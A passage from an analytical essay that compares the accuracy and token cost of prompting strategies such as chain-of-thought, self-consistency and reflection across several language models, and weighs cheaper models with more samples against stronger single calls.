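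On GSM8K, averaged over ten models, chain-of-thought was 89% accurate and used 257 tokens. With C set to 0.0005, its index is 0.89 × e^(−0.1285), or 0.783. Self-consistency used three times as many tokens as chain-of-thought, so it probably drew three samples. The next table applies the formula to the published averages for three strategies.

| Cost concern | Plain prompt (218 tokens) | Chain-of-thought (257) | Self-consistency (773) |
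| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (0) | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.950 |
| Slight (0.00025) | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| Moderate (0.0005) | 0.771 | 0.783 | 0.645 |
| Elevated (0.001) | 0.692 | 0.688 | 0.439 |
| Major (0.002) | 0.556 | 0.532 | 0.202 |

Each of the three strategies comes first at some level, so the ranking depends on C as much as on the measurements. The value at which two strategies tie is

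C* = ln(A₂ / A₁) / (T₂ − T₁)

For self-consistency and chain-of-thought, this is about 0.00013, half the "slight" level that McDonald and colleagues recommend for "production with ample resources". Self-consistency therefore seems worth its extra cost to almost no one.

Converting C into money suggests otherwise. At the slight level, 40 extra tokens lower the index by 1%, about as much as losing 0.9 points of accuracy. Forty output tokens cost 0.04 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, so a user who accepts this trade-off values an extra correct answer at about 4 cents, which is too low for most business uses. The break-even rule in the section on probability theory instead uses the value of a correct answer, which is easier to estimate than C.

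In one of the paper's examples, a company uses GPT-4 to answer a million customer questions a day, at $45 per million tokens. The index favours replacing chain-of-thought with a plain prompt, which cuts tokens per question from 257 to 137 and accuracy from 89% to 86%. That saves $5,400 a day, or nearly $2 million a year. (The paper gives $134,700, which doesn't match its inputs.) But it also produces 30,000 more wrong answers a day, so the company saves only 18 cents per extra wrong answer. The change loses money if each of those leads to even a short call with a human agent.

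McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that the index ignores the cost of errors and treats input and output tokens alike. Some of the accuracy figures should also be read with caution. On a three-option test of ambiguous pronouns, self-consistency raised accuracy from 60% to 76%. Taking the majority of three independent samples could have raised it to at most 70%, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed as well.

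### Small models that reflect and larger models that don't

A user can pay for a better model instead of buying more calls to the same one. Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, compared these options for Amazon, using four of its Nova models and three Claude models. Each model answered once and then reconsidered its answer zero, one or three times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also reason first, with a budget of 1,024 or 4,096 thinking tokens.

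On 100 MATH-500 problems, Nova Micro, the smallest model, rose from 22% to 71% after one round of reflection and 72% after three. That put it ahead of Claude 3.5 Haiku without reflection, which scored 64% and cost 0.15 cents per problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 74% to 86% after one round and 88% after three.

A 49-point gain from asking a model to reconsider its answer is hard to reconcile with the budget-matched experiments, where self-judged revision rarely helped. Perhaps Nova Micro's first responses often lacked working or a final answer that the program could read, and the second call fixed that. In a closer analysis of Nova Micro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which fits this explanation. That analysis also put Nova Micro's starting accuracy at 30% instead of 22%. The gain can't count as evidence for reflection itself without a test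 of one longer call or several votes.

The best mathematics score, 93%, came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the larger thinking budget. Each problem cost 2.24 cents and took 28 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for Haiku. This setting costs 15 times as much as plain Haiku, and each extra correct answer costs about 7 cents. The smaller thinking budget did worse than one round of reflection that took equally long.

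On the other three tasks, the more expensive model was often a poor purchase:

- **Database queries.** Nova Lite with one reflection scored 74% in about three seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with three reflections scored 71% and took over 35. Reflection lowered the scores of several models, and showing them the result of running the query helped some and hurt others.
- **Sentiment of film reviews.** One reflection raised Nova Micro from 85% to 95%, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 95.7% on a single call, at an eighteenth of the cost.
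- **Translation.** Nova Pro beat every Claude setting on an automatic metric and was faster than Haiku. One reflection made Nova Micro, Lite and Pro worse.

Each task used only 100 to 200 examples or a handful of databases, so differences of a few points are uncertain. All these models are also out of date. Still, price was a bad guide to which model would do best on a given task.

On a 1,000-token database, prompt caching cut the cost of three rounds of reflection by at most 28% and hardly changed the waiting time. Butler and colleagues had expected savings of up to tenfold, but the model still had to write every new answer at the full output price.

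They also tried reflection on 102 marketing texts that the fashion retailer Zalando wanted to adapt for other countries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote and judged the adaptations. It rated the German versions at least as good as a human copywriter's 38% of the time without reflection and 47% with it. The French and Spanish versions each gained one percentage point. Because the model judged its own work, even the German gain needs confirmation from readers.

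### A stronger model or more samples

On the finance exam's essays, the ten reasoning models averaged 73.4 with the best-of-three strategy and the other 13 models averaged 55.7, going by the individual scores that Shetty and colleagues list. That 18-point gap is almost five times the average gain from replacing one plain draft with the best of five. The reasoning models took about three times as long. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the paper's main results, 76.7%, with a plain prompt. With a three-sample vote it scored 75.0%, one fewer correct answer.

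At current prices, a chain of thought from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 1.6 cents in the worked example, while five from Sol cost 2 cents. If Sol gets 20% of a company's questions wrong, and a vote over eight samples removes about a quarter of those errors, as it did in Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, 15% would still be wrong. One call to Astra costs half as much as eight to Sol, so Astra is the better purchase if it gets fewer than 15% wrong. If it gets 18% wrong, voting with Sol is more accurate but more expensive. The company could find out which case applies by testing both options on a sample of its own questions, which would cost a few dollars.

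A more expensive model sometimes performs little better than a cheaper one. OpenAI reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

Newer models also keep lowering the price of a given level of quality. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens (*Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum). In September, GPT-6 Luna replaced it at $0.10 and $0.50, with better benchmark results (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Newer models can also need fewer tokens. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol outscores GPT-6 Astra on the LifeVal benchmark at about a seventh of the cost (Newsroom America). Sol's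 tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, so it probably also used fewer of them.

GPT-6.2 Sol came out only about two months after GPT-6 Astra. If a company's tasks follow the same pattern as LifeVal, it can replace one call to Astra with seven to Sol at the same price. The price of Luna's output fell 12-fold between July and September, slightly more than the 11-fold cost of five-sample voting in the finance exam. Plain prompts get cheaper too, so voting still costs the same multiple of a plain prompt, but it becomes worth its price for more answers. A company that switches models also has to test its prompting strategies again.

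People who already use the strongest model for their task can't buy a better one, so their options are more reasoning effort, more samples or an outside check.
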